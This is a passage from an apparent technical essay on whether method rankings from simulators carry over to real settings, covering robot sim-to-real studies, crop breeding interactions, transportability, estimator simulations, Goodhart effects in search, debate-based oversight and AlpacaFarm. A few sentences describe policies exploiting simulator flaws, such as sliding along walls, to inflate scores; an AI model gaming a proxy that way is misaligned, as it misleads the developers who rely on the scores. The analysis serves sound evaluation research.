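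Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings with the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error, which raised the correlation for the success rate to 0.844. Real robots do move imprecisely, and Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not match reality. The table shows the results for the route score. The Spearman, MMRV and regret values are calculated from the rounded scores they published.

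| Measure | Challenge settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrongly ordered pairs, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| MMRV | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| Selection regret | 0 | 0 |

Tuning improved every measure except regret, which was already zero because the same depth-camera policy came first on the robot and in both versions of the simulator. A developer choosing by the route score would have picked the best policy without tuning. Tuning matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a change to a mediocre policy improves it, since that depends on the ranking below first place.

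### Matching what the robot sees and does

Picking things up is harder to simulate than driving around a room, because the robot has to touch and move objects. Li, Hsu and colleagues built a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER to test policies trained on data from real robots. They tried to reduce two differences between simulation and reality that they expected to affect the ranking, rather than copy every detail.

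The first was control, because the same command should move the simulated and real arms in the same way. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated movements matched the recorded ones. The second was appearance, so they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the robot arm.

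Across three tasks with six policies, SIMPLER had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with the real results and an average MMRV of 0.056. An easier way to rank policies is to measure how well they predict the actions in recorded demonstrations left out of training. This did much worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

Li, Hsu and colleagues also removed their corrections to see which ones mattered. On a task where the robot picks up a can, the MMRV was 0.031 with the adjusted joints, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings. With three policies that open and close drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual corrections and 0.050 with all of them. It rose to 0.142 when they corrected the background and the drawer but not the robot arm, so a more realistic simulator can rank policies less accurately than a cruder one. The researchers suspect that the policies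 react badly to scenes whose parts look mismatched.

Policies also differ in how much appearance affects them. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the uncorrected simulated arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive. Li, Hsu and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies. This is stronger evidence than a match with existing results, because they made the prediction in simulation before testing it on the robot.

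### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies have found everything from weak to nearly perfect agreement. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, compared nine policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark with separate leaderboards for simulated and real robots. The Spearman correlation between the leaderboards was 0.58 for success rate and 0.18 for progress, which measures how far a policy gets before it fails or finishes. They conclude that performance in simulation cannot represent real-world performance.

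*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on the same five policies and nine tasks. It varies the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects the robot handles. The average Spearman correlation with the real robot was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.402, far below the 0.924 in the original study, which used a different robot and different tasks and policies. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured in one comparison will hold in the next.

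Three other teams built their simulations from recordings of the real site. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a workspace from a short video and tested three policies on two tasks. The simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 percentage points below the real rates, but the simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated the reconstruction of scenes from video and tested three or five policies on each of seven tasks.

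In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. They trained each method once with simulated robot demonstrations and once with real ones, then tested the first set of policies in simulation and the second on real robots. Most of the other studies tested the same finished policy in both settings, so this comparison is closer to the problem of choosing a training method.

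For RoboDojo, the table uses progress, with Pearson and MMRV values calculated from the published leaderboards. For REALM, SIMPLER and SimFoundry, it gives averages over several comparisons.

| Environment | What was compared | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, original study | 6 policies | 0.92 | not given | 0.056 |
| RoboDojo | 9 policies | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| REALM | 5 policies | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
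| DREAM | 3 policies | 0.98 and 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| H2RBench | 4 methods on 4 tasks | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| SimFoundry | 3 or 5 policies | 0.91 | not given | 0.018 |

RoboDojo looks much worse than the others by Spearman correlation, but its MMRV is not far above SIMPLER's. Its selection regret for these nine policies is zero, because the policy π0.5 has the highest success rate and makes the most progress both in simulation and on the robot.

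The three simulators in *A Practical Recipe* also compare differently on regret than on correlation. REALM and VLA-Arena have different correlations, but both rank π0.5 first under all four kinds of variation, so they lead to the same choices. On the real robot, π0.5 came first under three of the four. A developer who always used π0.5, without consulting either simulator, would have done equally well.

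### Reconstructed scenes and contact physics

DREAM, H2RBench and SimFoundry test simulated and real robots in versions of the same place. RoboDojo's leaderboards cover different sets of tasks, with only six in common. Some of the disagreement between the leaderboards may therefore come from the choice of tasks, and even a perfect simulator wouldn't remove that part.

The correlation also depends on the quality of the reconstruction. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles that made up their scanned room, it fell by 23%. Even a reconstructed scene doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system that also reconstructs real scenes, and found a Pearson correlation more than 0.59 lower than in SimFoundry. PolaRiS does better when developers first fine-tune the policies briefly on data from its simulator, which Ranawaka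 and colleagues deliberately didn't do for either system.

Physical contact is another source of error. Liu and colleagues compared each policy's progress in simulation and on the real robot for the six tasks that RoboDojo's leaderboards share. On average, policies did better on the real robot at filling a pen holder. Some did only slightly worse there at stacking bowls or sweeping blocks, but most did much worse at classifying objects, hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. When parts have to fit together, a small error in friction, shape or position can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

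These results concern scores, but contact errors change the ranking only if they affect some policies more than others, as sliding did in Habitat. We can learn little about this problem from DREAM's success, because its tasks involve placing a block in a bowl and fruit on a plate, and its method assumes rigid objects in an otherwise still scene.

### How far apart the methods are

It's easier to rank methods correctly when their true scores are far apart. Suppose a simulator gives every policy's true success rate exactly, and the only errors come from the limited number of robot trials. With many policies, the Pearson correlation would then be about

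σ / √(σ² + ε²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true success rates and ε is the standard deviation of the trial error. For policies that succeed about half the time, 15 trials give ε = √(0.5 × 0.5/15) = 0.13. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is about 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 0.36, although the simulator is perfect in both cases.

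Researchers can therefore raise the correlation through their choice of policies. SIMPLER's six policies included three versions of one policy, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Sato and colleagues added a policy trained from scratch to widen the range of performance. Including stronger and weaker policies is reasonable, because comparing policies that all fail is uninformative. Ranawaka and colleagues gave their untuned policies easier tasks for the same reason. But a simulator that distinguishes a barely trained policy from a finished one may still fail to distinguish two finished ones, and developers usually have to choose between finished policies.

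The policies in RoboDojo lack such a spread. Eight of the nine succeeded on the real robot less than 5% of the time. Measured by progress, six of the nine scored between 27.0% and 31.6%. The simulator ranked this group in a very different order, which is why the Spearman correlation is so low. The Pearson correlation is 0.75, but it falls to 0.32 without π0.5, which is far ahead of the others. So π0.5 is first on both leaderboards, but the results provide little evidence about whether the simulator can rank the other eight.

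MMRV has the opposite bias. When all real scores are within 5 percentage points of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator reverses the whole order. A low MMRV can therefore mean either that the ranking is accurate or that the methods have nearly equal real scores. Readers need the range of real scores to tell which.

### How many methods and how many trials

DREAM ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, but this is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six. With only three points, a Pearson correlation of 0.98 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.13, meaning that unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 13% of the time. Both rankings would be correct by chance one time in 36 if the tasks were independent. But both tasks compared the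 same three types of policy, and a type that is generally better would probably lead on both.

With five methods, the chance of getting a perfect order at random falls to 1 in 120. A Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more is still fairly common, since 14 of the 120 orders (about 12%) reach it. This is also why the correlations for individual conditions in *A Practical Recipe* vary so much. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0 when the visual conditions changed and 1 when the instructions changed.

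A correlation based on nine policies is still very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.90 for Habitat's original correlation of 0.603, and 0.50 to 0.97 for the tuned value of 0.875. The intervals overlap, but the improvement is more credible than the overlap suggests because both values come from the same nine policies. The approximation can't be used with only three policies because it divides by √(n − 3), where n is the number of policies, and this would be zero.

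More trials per method also help, because they make each real score more accurate. If the real ranking is partly wrong, even a perfect simulator will appear to make mistakes. Sato and colleagues ran 15 trials per policy and task. In their second experiment, π0.5 and a smaller policy called SmolVLA each learned the block task from 100 human demonstrations, then succeeded in 13 and 11 of the 15 trials. If two trials had gone differently, the policies could have tied. *A Practical Recipe* reports five real trials for each policy, task and kind of variation. Over nine tasks, that makes 45 trials per policy and kind of variation, which leaves a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

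Researchers sometimes pool several tasks to get more data points, but this can hide errors in the ranking of methods. H2RBench's correlations cover 16 combinations of method and task. Suppose four methods are tested on four tasks that differ so much in difficulty that every method does better on an easier task than any method does on a harder one. If a simulator ranks the tasks correctly by difficulty but reverses the order of the methods on every task, the squared rank differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 within each task and 80 in total. The pooled Spearman correlation is then 1 − 480/4,080 = 0.88, which is higher than H2RBench's 0.85.

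H2RBench's tasks overlap more than this, and its low MMRV makes large reversals unlikely, because methods ranked in the wrong order within a task count towards it. But the pooled correlation alone can't show whether a developer would choose the right method for a particular task. A separate correlation for each task would measure this, but each would be based on only four methods.

### Tuning for agreement

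Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator to maximise the correlation, whereas *A Practical Recipe* changes the policies. A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Fine-tuning each policy on a few simulated demonstrations can reduce this effect, so that the remaining differences in performance better reflect how good the policies are.

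In REALM, fine-tuning raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Some policies got worse at particular tasks, such as stacking cubes, but the fine-tuning was meant to make the simulator's results more predictive, not to improve the policies. The gain is smaller than it looks because the study covers only five policies under four kinds of variation. Across the four rankings, the sum of the squared rank differences fell from 24 to 10, equivalent to removing seven swaps between neighbouring policies.

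Fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations per task gave the best results. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator was worse at predicting which kinds of variation would hurt each policy than it had been with no fine-tuning. This is probably because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and responded less to changes such as a reworded instruction.

When researchers try many simulator settings and keep the one with the highest agreement, that agreement can also arise by luck. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, chose the one with the best correlation across nine policies, and reported its correlation on the same nine policies. If 22 independent simulators had no predictive value, the probability that at least one would rank three methods correctly would be 1 − (5/6)²² = 98%. For five methods, it would be 1 − (119/120)²² = 17%. For nine methods with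 normally distributed scores, the probability that at least one would reach a Pearson correlation of 0.875 would be about 2%.

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement in Habitat. Turning sliding off also had an independent justification, since the real robot stops when it hits something. But the correlation would probably be lower for new policies, because the search favoured settings that happened to suit these nine. Researchers could check this by tuning the simulator on some policies and measuring the agreement on others.

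The same problem affects the plan to revise synthetic debates until they reproduce the rankings found in natural-language experiments. If the ranking covers only debate, consultancy and no help, developers who try 22 useless environments will almost certainly find one that matches by chance.

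## When should a ranking be expected to survive the move?

A simulator that ranked old methods correctly may still rank a new one wrongly. How likely this is depends on why methods score differently in different environments. Plant breeders have long studied this question, because they test crop varieties in a few trial fields and want to know which will do best on farms elsewhere.

### Method, environment and interaction

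Breeders split a variety's yield into parts, using the basic model in *From Genotype × Environment Interaction to Gene × Environment Interaction*. For methods and test environments, the model becomes

yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + eⱼ + wᵢⱼ + error

where yᵢⱼ is the score of method *i* in environment *j* and μ is the average over all methods and environments. The method effect mᵢ is how much better the method is than average, and the environment effect eⱼ is how much easier the environment is than average. The interaction wᵢⱼ is what this particular method gains or loses in this particular environment. The error comes from the limited number of trials.

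Leaving the error aside, method A's lead over method B in environment *j* is

(m_A − m_B) + (w_Aj − w_Bj)

The terms μ and eⱼ are the same for both methods, so they cancel when the methods are compared. A simulator can therefore be much easier or harder than the target system without changing the order. The order changes only if the interactions favour the weaker method by more than the difference between the method effects. Suppose A is 6 points better than B on average. If the interactions on the target favour B by 5 points, A still wins by 1, but if they favour B by 9, A loses by 3.

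*Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* distinguishes four patterns. The gap between two varieties can stay the same from one environment to another (additive), grow (divergence), shrink (convergence) or change sign (crossover). Breeders can judge varieties in a few representative environments unless there is a crossover, in which case they have to test in all the target environments.

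Medical statisticians call a crossover a qualitative interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* cites the cancer drug tamoxifen as an example of the milder, quantitative kind, because it helps patients with two types of early breast cancer but helps one group more. Quantitative interactions can depend on the scale. Suppose A and B are right 90% and 80% of the time in a simulator, and 60% and 40% of the time on the target. A's lead grows from 10 to 20 points, but its advantage shrinks if we compare the ratio of errors, since A makes half as many errors as B in the simulator and two thirds as many on the target. A is better in both places on either scale, so someone who only needs the order can ignore any interaction that isn't a crossover.

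Crop varieties fairly often change rank between environments. In *Assessing the Impact of Yield Plasticity on Hybrid Performance in Maize*, a model fitted to 31 environments predicted that 14.6% of pairs of maize hybrids would change order between the lowest-yielding and the highest-yielding environment. About a third of the pairs that changed order differed by more than 0.63 tonnes per hectare in the highest-yielding environment, so not all the reversals were between hybrids with similar yields.

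The balance between method effects and interactions determines how many reversals to expect. *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models* measures this balance by the share of variance that comes from the main effect:

v = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_w)

where σ²_m is the variance of the method effects and σ²_w the variance of the interactions. Suppose that all these effects are normally distributed and that a method's interaction with the simulator is unrelated to its interaction with the target. Then *v* is also the correlation between scores in the two places, and two randomly chosen methods keep their order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*v*)/π.

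| Share of variance from method effects | Probability that a pair keeps its order |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

Even if interactions account for only a tenth of the variance, about one pair of methods in seven changes order. Most of these pairs will have similar method effects.

### The mix of problems

A simulator usually generates many problems and reports an average, so the ranking also depends on how often each kind of problem appears. *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population* considers two crop varieties whose ranking reverses between two types of environment, and varies how common each type is in the trials and among the farms the breeder is targeting.

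*Synthetic scalable oversight* warns that the same thing can happen with oversight protocols whose accuracy depends on clustering. Suppose protocol A beats B by 10 points on clustered problems and trails it by 20 on unclustered ones. If 80% of the simulated problems are clustered, A leads by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If only half the real problems are clustered, A trails by 5. The simulated ranking is wrong for the real problems even though the simulator gives the exact gap for each kind, because A is better overall only when more than two thirds of the problems are clustered.

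A developer who knows what share of real problems are clustered can easily fix this mistake. They can weight the simulator's result for each kind of problem by how common that kind is in reality.

### Different structures behind the same data

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a correction is justified. They consider a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, its effect in New York is

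P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and an asterisk marks New York. The notation do(*x*) means that the researchers assign the treatment rather than observe who takes it. For AI methods, *x* would be the method, *y* its score and *z* the kind of problem.

The formula can fail if researchers use a stand-in for the characteristic that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a case where researchers recorded language skill but not age. Language skill is related to age but doesn't affect the outcome. In an example with invented numbers, treatment A beats treatment B by 10 points among the young but trails it by 20 among the old, so their overall ranking depends on the age mix. Researchers in this example find that 35% of people in Los Angeles are fluent, compared with 50% in New York, a gap that could have at least two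 causes.

| | Los Angeles | New York, if its people are older | New York, if people of every age are more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are young | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Fluent among the young | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Fluent among the old | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Fluent overall | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| A's lead over B | 4 | −5 | 4 |

The fluency figures are the same under both explanations, but the better treatment is different. Weighting the Los Angeles results by fluency gives A a lead of 2.4 points, which is the wrong size in both cases and the wrong sign if New Yorkers are older. Testing more people for fluency wouldn't show which explanation is right, but asking a few of them their age would.

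Designers who fit a graph world to records of real work have the same problem. Because mathlib is selective, many different collections of possible theorems are consistent with it, and the bounty rule, which rewards any proof, would do well in some of them and badly in others. Similarly, three supporting claims in a debate transcript may look the same whether they come from three independent studies or from one dataset, and in the earlier example that difference decided which protocol was better.

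In statistics, a quantity is identifiable, by Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same visible data also give it the same value. For a ranking to transfer, it is enough that all such models put A ahead of B, even if the size of the lead varies. For example, if every hidden structure that fits the data gives A a lead of between 2 and 9 points, A ranks above B even though its exact lead is unknown.

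A designer can check whether a ranking depends on details missing from the records by building several environments that fit the same records but differ in those details. The several graphs considered for mathematics during the development of the graph worlds could be a starting point. If the same reward rule ranks first with every graph, its lead doesn't depend on the choice among them. It could still depend on something all the graphs omit, such as the risk of false proofs.

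Pearl and Bareinboim represent possible differences between two settings in a selection diagram, a graph of causes and effects with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both settings. Their criteria show whether the shared mechanisms are enough to carry the result over, and which measurements the formula for doing so needs. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends this to arbitrary diagrams. If there is an arrow into every variable, the experiment contributes nothing and researchers have to start again in the new setting.

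In a synthetic debate, one of these arrows might point to the mix of problems, which weighting can correct for. Another might point to the judge's verdict, because real judges may react differently to the same arguments. Weighting the problems can't correct for this, so researchers would need results from real judges. Weighting is also more complicated when the protocol affects the characteristic used for the weights, for example if debate brings out more claims than consultancy does. Each protocol then needs its own weights, which are the frequencies it would produce on the target, P\*(z | do(x)).

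These criteria cover the worst case, in which any variable might change the effect of any other. Pearl and Bareinboim note that more results carry over if researchers assume that some relationships don't interact. In the breeders' model, this means setting the interaction terms to zero, which guarantees that the order of methods stays the same. But researchers need separate evidence for this assumption, and they can't get it from a simulator whose designer left those interactions out.

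### Simulations that imitate a real dataset

A natural response is to make the simulator resemble the target more closely. Economists have tried this when choosing between estimators, which are procedures for calculating, say, the effect of a training programme from data on people who did and didn't take part. Nobody knows the true effect in the real data, so some recommended simulating similar data with a known effect and choosing the estimator that does best there. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2019) tested two versions of this idea.

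The placebo design uses only people who did not take part. It assigns an imaginary treatment to some of them, favouring those who resemble real participants. Because the treatment is imaginary, its true effect is zero. The structured design fits probability distributions to the variables in the dataset, such as earnings given race and treatment, and draws artificial people from them. The true effect can be calculated from the fitted distributions.

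Advani and colleagues first analysed a choice between two estimators with normally distributed results. They judged each by its mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the average error over many samples, and variance measures how much the estimates differ from sample to sample. In the following example, the simulator reproduces both variances but not the second estimator's bias.

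| | Squared bias | Variance | True mean squared error | Error in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Estimator 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The simulator picks estimator 2, although its true error is two and a half times as large. In general, if estimator 1 is unbiased and has the larger variance, missing a bias of *b* in estimator 2 leads to the wrong choice when

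|b| > √((σ₁² − σ₂²)/n)

where σ₁²/n and σ₂²/n are the two variances and *n* is the sample size. In the example, the bias is 0.3 and the threshold is √0.03 = 0.17. The threshold falls as the sample grows, because more data reduces variance but not bias. A simulator that misses a bias is therefore more likely to mislead researchers who have a lot of data.

If neither estimator is biased, the simulator only has to get the order of the variances right. Advani and colleagues conclude that these simulations are guaranteed to pick the better estimator only if they reproduce both the biases and the order of the variances. When the biases differ, the sizes of the variances matter too. Suppose the simulator reproduces the bias in the example but draws samples a quarter the size of the real sample. Both variances are then four times as large, so the errors are 0.16 for estimator 1 and 0.09 + 0.04 =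 0.13 for estimator 2, and the simulator again picks the wrong estimator.

Next, the researchers created 1,000 artificial datasets for which they knew which of two estimators was better. The estimators were linear regression and inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to non-participants who resemble participants. Outcomes varied more among participants than among non-participants, which made weighting the better choice. The placebo design couldn't reproduce this difference, because its imaginary participants are really non-participants. It chose correctly for only 1.9% of the datasets, and the structured design for 3.0%. When the researchers made outcomes equally variable in both groups, the placebo design chose correctly 97.6% of the time and the structured design 100%.

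In another set of simulations, people's characteristics affected their outcomes differently with and without treatment, which biased the regression. The placebo design was right 2.3% of the time and the structured design 0.2%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both did so much worse than chance because they were wrong in the same way on almost every dataset, and repeating a simulation more often doesn't correct that kind of error.

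### Results on the job-training data

Advani and colleagues used data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, a work experience programme for disadvantaged Americans in the 1970s. The programme chose its participants at random from eligible people, so comparing them with the control group gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect on earnings, $1,794. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys to see which estimators could still recover the experimental result. Advani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from such data, ran both designs on each one, and compared the simulated ranking of seven estimators with the real one.

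They repeated this in two other ways. Since the $1,794 is itself an estimate, the second version treated the experiment's control group as participants, which makes the true effect exactly zero. The third version used a constructed population with no hidden differences between participants and non-participants, because all seven estimators assume there are none.

The researchers used the bootstrap as a benchmark, which repeatedly draws new samples from the real sample. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random rankings have an average tau of zero.

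| Version | Ranking by | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Bias | −0.21 | −0.37 | 0.02 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Control group | Bias | −0.27 | −0.47 | 0.32 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Constructed population | Bias | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

In two of the three versions, choosing an estimator by its simulated bias was worse than choosing at random. In the first version, the average bias was about $500 for the estimator chosen by the placebo design and $620 for the one chosen by the structured design, compared with $200 for a randomly chosen estimator. The estimators chosen by simulation had on average more than 30 times the bias of the best one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the best estimator was off by only $16.

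The rankings by mean squared error were much better. Advani and colleagues explain that differences in variance mostly determined these rankings, and that both designs reproduced variances well. The bootstrap, which requires far fewer decisions from the researcher, was better still in the first two versions but somewhat worse than the simulations in the third.

The bootstrap can't measure bias reliably either, because it treats each estimator's result on the original sample as the truth. So the simulations were good at showing what researchers could already learn by resampling their data, but poor at detecting systematic errors, for which resampling is little help. This evidence covers only one dataset and seven estimators, and the estimators are statistical formulas that don't learn to exploit a simulator. But the simulations could copy a real dataset, an advantage that a synthetic debate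 lacks.

Advani and colleagues recommend using several estimators and comparing the results. They also suggest varying features of the simulation, such as the sample size, to learn which ones affect each estimator, instead of trying to copy a particular dataset. The designer of a graph world could vary clustering in the same way and report, for example, that A beats B when clustering is above a certain level. A developer could then compare that level with what is known about the target.

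### Searching for the highest score

So far, the methods have been a fixed list. A search adds another problem, because it favours methods whose simulator scores are too high. In the simplest model, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a method's score is its true value *X* plus an independent error *Z*. If both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, the expected true value of a method that scores *s* is

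E[X] + (s − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If *X* and *Z* have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A method that scores 20 points above average can then be expected to be only 10 points better than average, with the other 10 points due to error.

The size of the search affects the size of this error in points. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points, and compare the winner of 4 randomly chosen rules with the winner of 4,000, about the number in the developers' search for mathematics.

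| Rules compared | Winner's lead over the average rule, simulated | Winner's lead, real | Best rule's lead, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4,000 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 18.1 |

The larger search finds a better rule, but the winner's score is almost 13 points above its true value instead of less than 4, and the expected selection regret grows from 1.5 points to 5.3. These numbers are only illustrative, because the developers' search doesn't draw rules at random. But its winner was selected much more heavily than the three hand-designed rules, so its simulated lead over them is probably too large.

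Testing the winner on fresh random graphs removes the error due to lucky graphs or training runs, but not the error due to differences between the graphs and reality, because fresh graphs from the same process have the same differences. Several simulators with independent flaws would help more. With four of them, each with the same error variance as before, the variance of the average error falls to a quarter and the real share of the winner's lead rises from 50% to 80%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also suggest combining several measures of the same goal. Combining simulators doesn't help with flaws that they all share.

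A search also makes it harder to rank the best candidates. When true values and errors have equal variance, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71, by the formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), but it is only 0.32 among methods that score more than two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this correlation approaches zero as the threshold rises, even in this case, which they call benign, where the average true value keeps increasing. A developer can therefore trust such a simulator to discard poor methods but not to choose between the top scorers.

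Errors may also depend on the true value. If *a* is the variance of the true values, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, the real share of a lead in Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal model is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If *c* is below −*a*, this is negative, and methods with higher scores are worse on average. For example, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5 give −0.5/2 = −0.25. This can happen when methods gain more from exploiting the simulator than from being good, and those exploits hurt them in reality. The navigation policies that slid along simulated walls are a mild example.

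### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential. They prove that when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of methods scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, so selecting for it gains almost nothing. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the expected true value instead rises without limit, provided true values have no upper bound.

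Suppose one rule in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the simulator that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its real quality. A comparison of four hand-designed rules would include such a rule only 0.4% of the time, so the simulator could still rank them perfectly. A search through 4,000 rules would include at least one 98% of the time, and the winner would then be only slightly better than an average rule.

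Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models for heavy tails and found the scores mostly consistent with light ones. They warn that errors in future reward models may have heavier tails, and that their favourable result assumes errors are independent of true value, which seems not to hold in practice. Without independence, true value can even fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to come with low true values, and the expected true value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

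### When a crude simulator is enough

A simulator can rank methods correctly even if its scores are inaccurate. Suppose it overrates or underrates every method by the same amount, and each method also has its own error of at most *d* points in either direction. The shared error, whatever its size, cancels when two methods are compared, so the difference between their scores is wrong by at most 2*d*. Any two methods more than 2*d* apart in the simulator are therefore in the right order, and the selection regret is at most 2*d*.

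In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, human judges were more accurate than model judges by 12 points with debate, 24 with consultancy and 12 with no help. These differences all equal 18 points plus or minus 6, so *d* = 6. Model judges were 22 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, which exceeds 2*d* = 12, so the order had to be the same for human judges. The model judges' 6-point gap between consultancy and no help was too small to guarantee the same order for human judges, although that order also held.

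This calculation needs results from both kinds of judge, which a developer won't have for a new protocol. They can estimate *d* from protocols tried in both settings and assume that the new one has a similar error. This assumption is more plausible for a variant of debate than for a rule found by search, since the search may have selected the rule because of its error.

A crude simulator is most useful for early decisions where the differences are large, such as discarding reward rules that fail badly. For close decisions, developers need evidence that the interactions are small. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that the usual tests for qualitative interactions are not very powerful, so finding no reversals in a few comparisons is weak evidence.

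Measuring the gap between two protocols in several environments is more informative than ranking them in one. Suppose protocol A is right 95% of the time when a debate has one relevant claim and loses 10 percentage points each time the number of claims grows tenfold, while protocol B starts at 85% and loses 5. With 10 claims, A leads by 85% to 80%. A researcher who tests only at that size would choose A, but also testing with one claim would show that A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5 as claims are added. If both trends continue, the protocols tie at 100 claims, and B leads by 65% to 55% at 10,000.

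## Do training methods chosen in simulation keep their ranking in real training?

To test whether a ranking of training methods carries over, researchers have to apply each method twice, once with simulated data and once with real data. This is expensive because the real data requires the human labels that the simulation was meant to replace. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did both in *AlpacaFarm*. They compared ways of teaching a language model to follow instructions, using GPT-4-era models to simulate human preferences.

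### Simulated raters and human raters

Every method started from the same model, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations (instructions with good answers). This model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair to create the real dataset, and language models did the same to create the simulated one.

Four of the methods went through both versions of the experiment:

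- PPO uses reinforcement learning to raise the score from a reward model trained on the labels, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
- Best-of-1,024 leaves the model as it is, samples 1,024 answers to each instruction and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected in this way.
- Binary FeedME has no reward model and simply fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair.

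A system's score was its win rate, the percentage of 805 test instructions on which raters preferred its answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Simulated raters judged the systems trained on simulated labels, and people judged the systems trained on human labels.

| System | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
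| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model (10,000 demonstrations) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.94. Dubois and colleagues' headline figure of 0.98 also includes systems they didn't train, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Those systems are the same in both versions, so only the raters differ. Their human ratings also range from 6.5% to 69.8%, so most of them are easy to rank.

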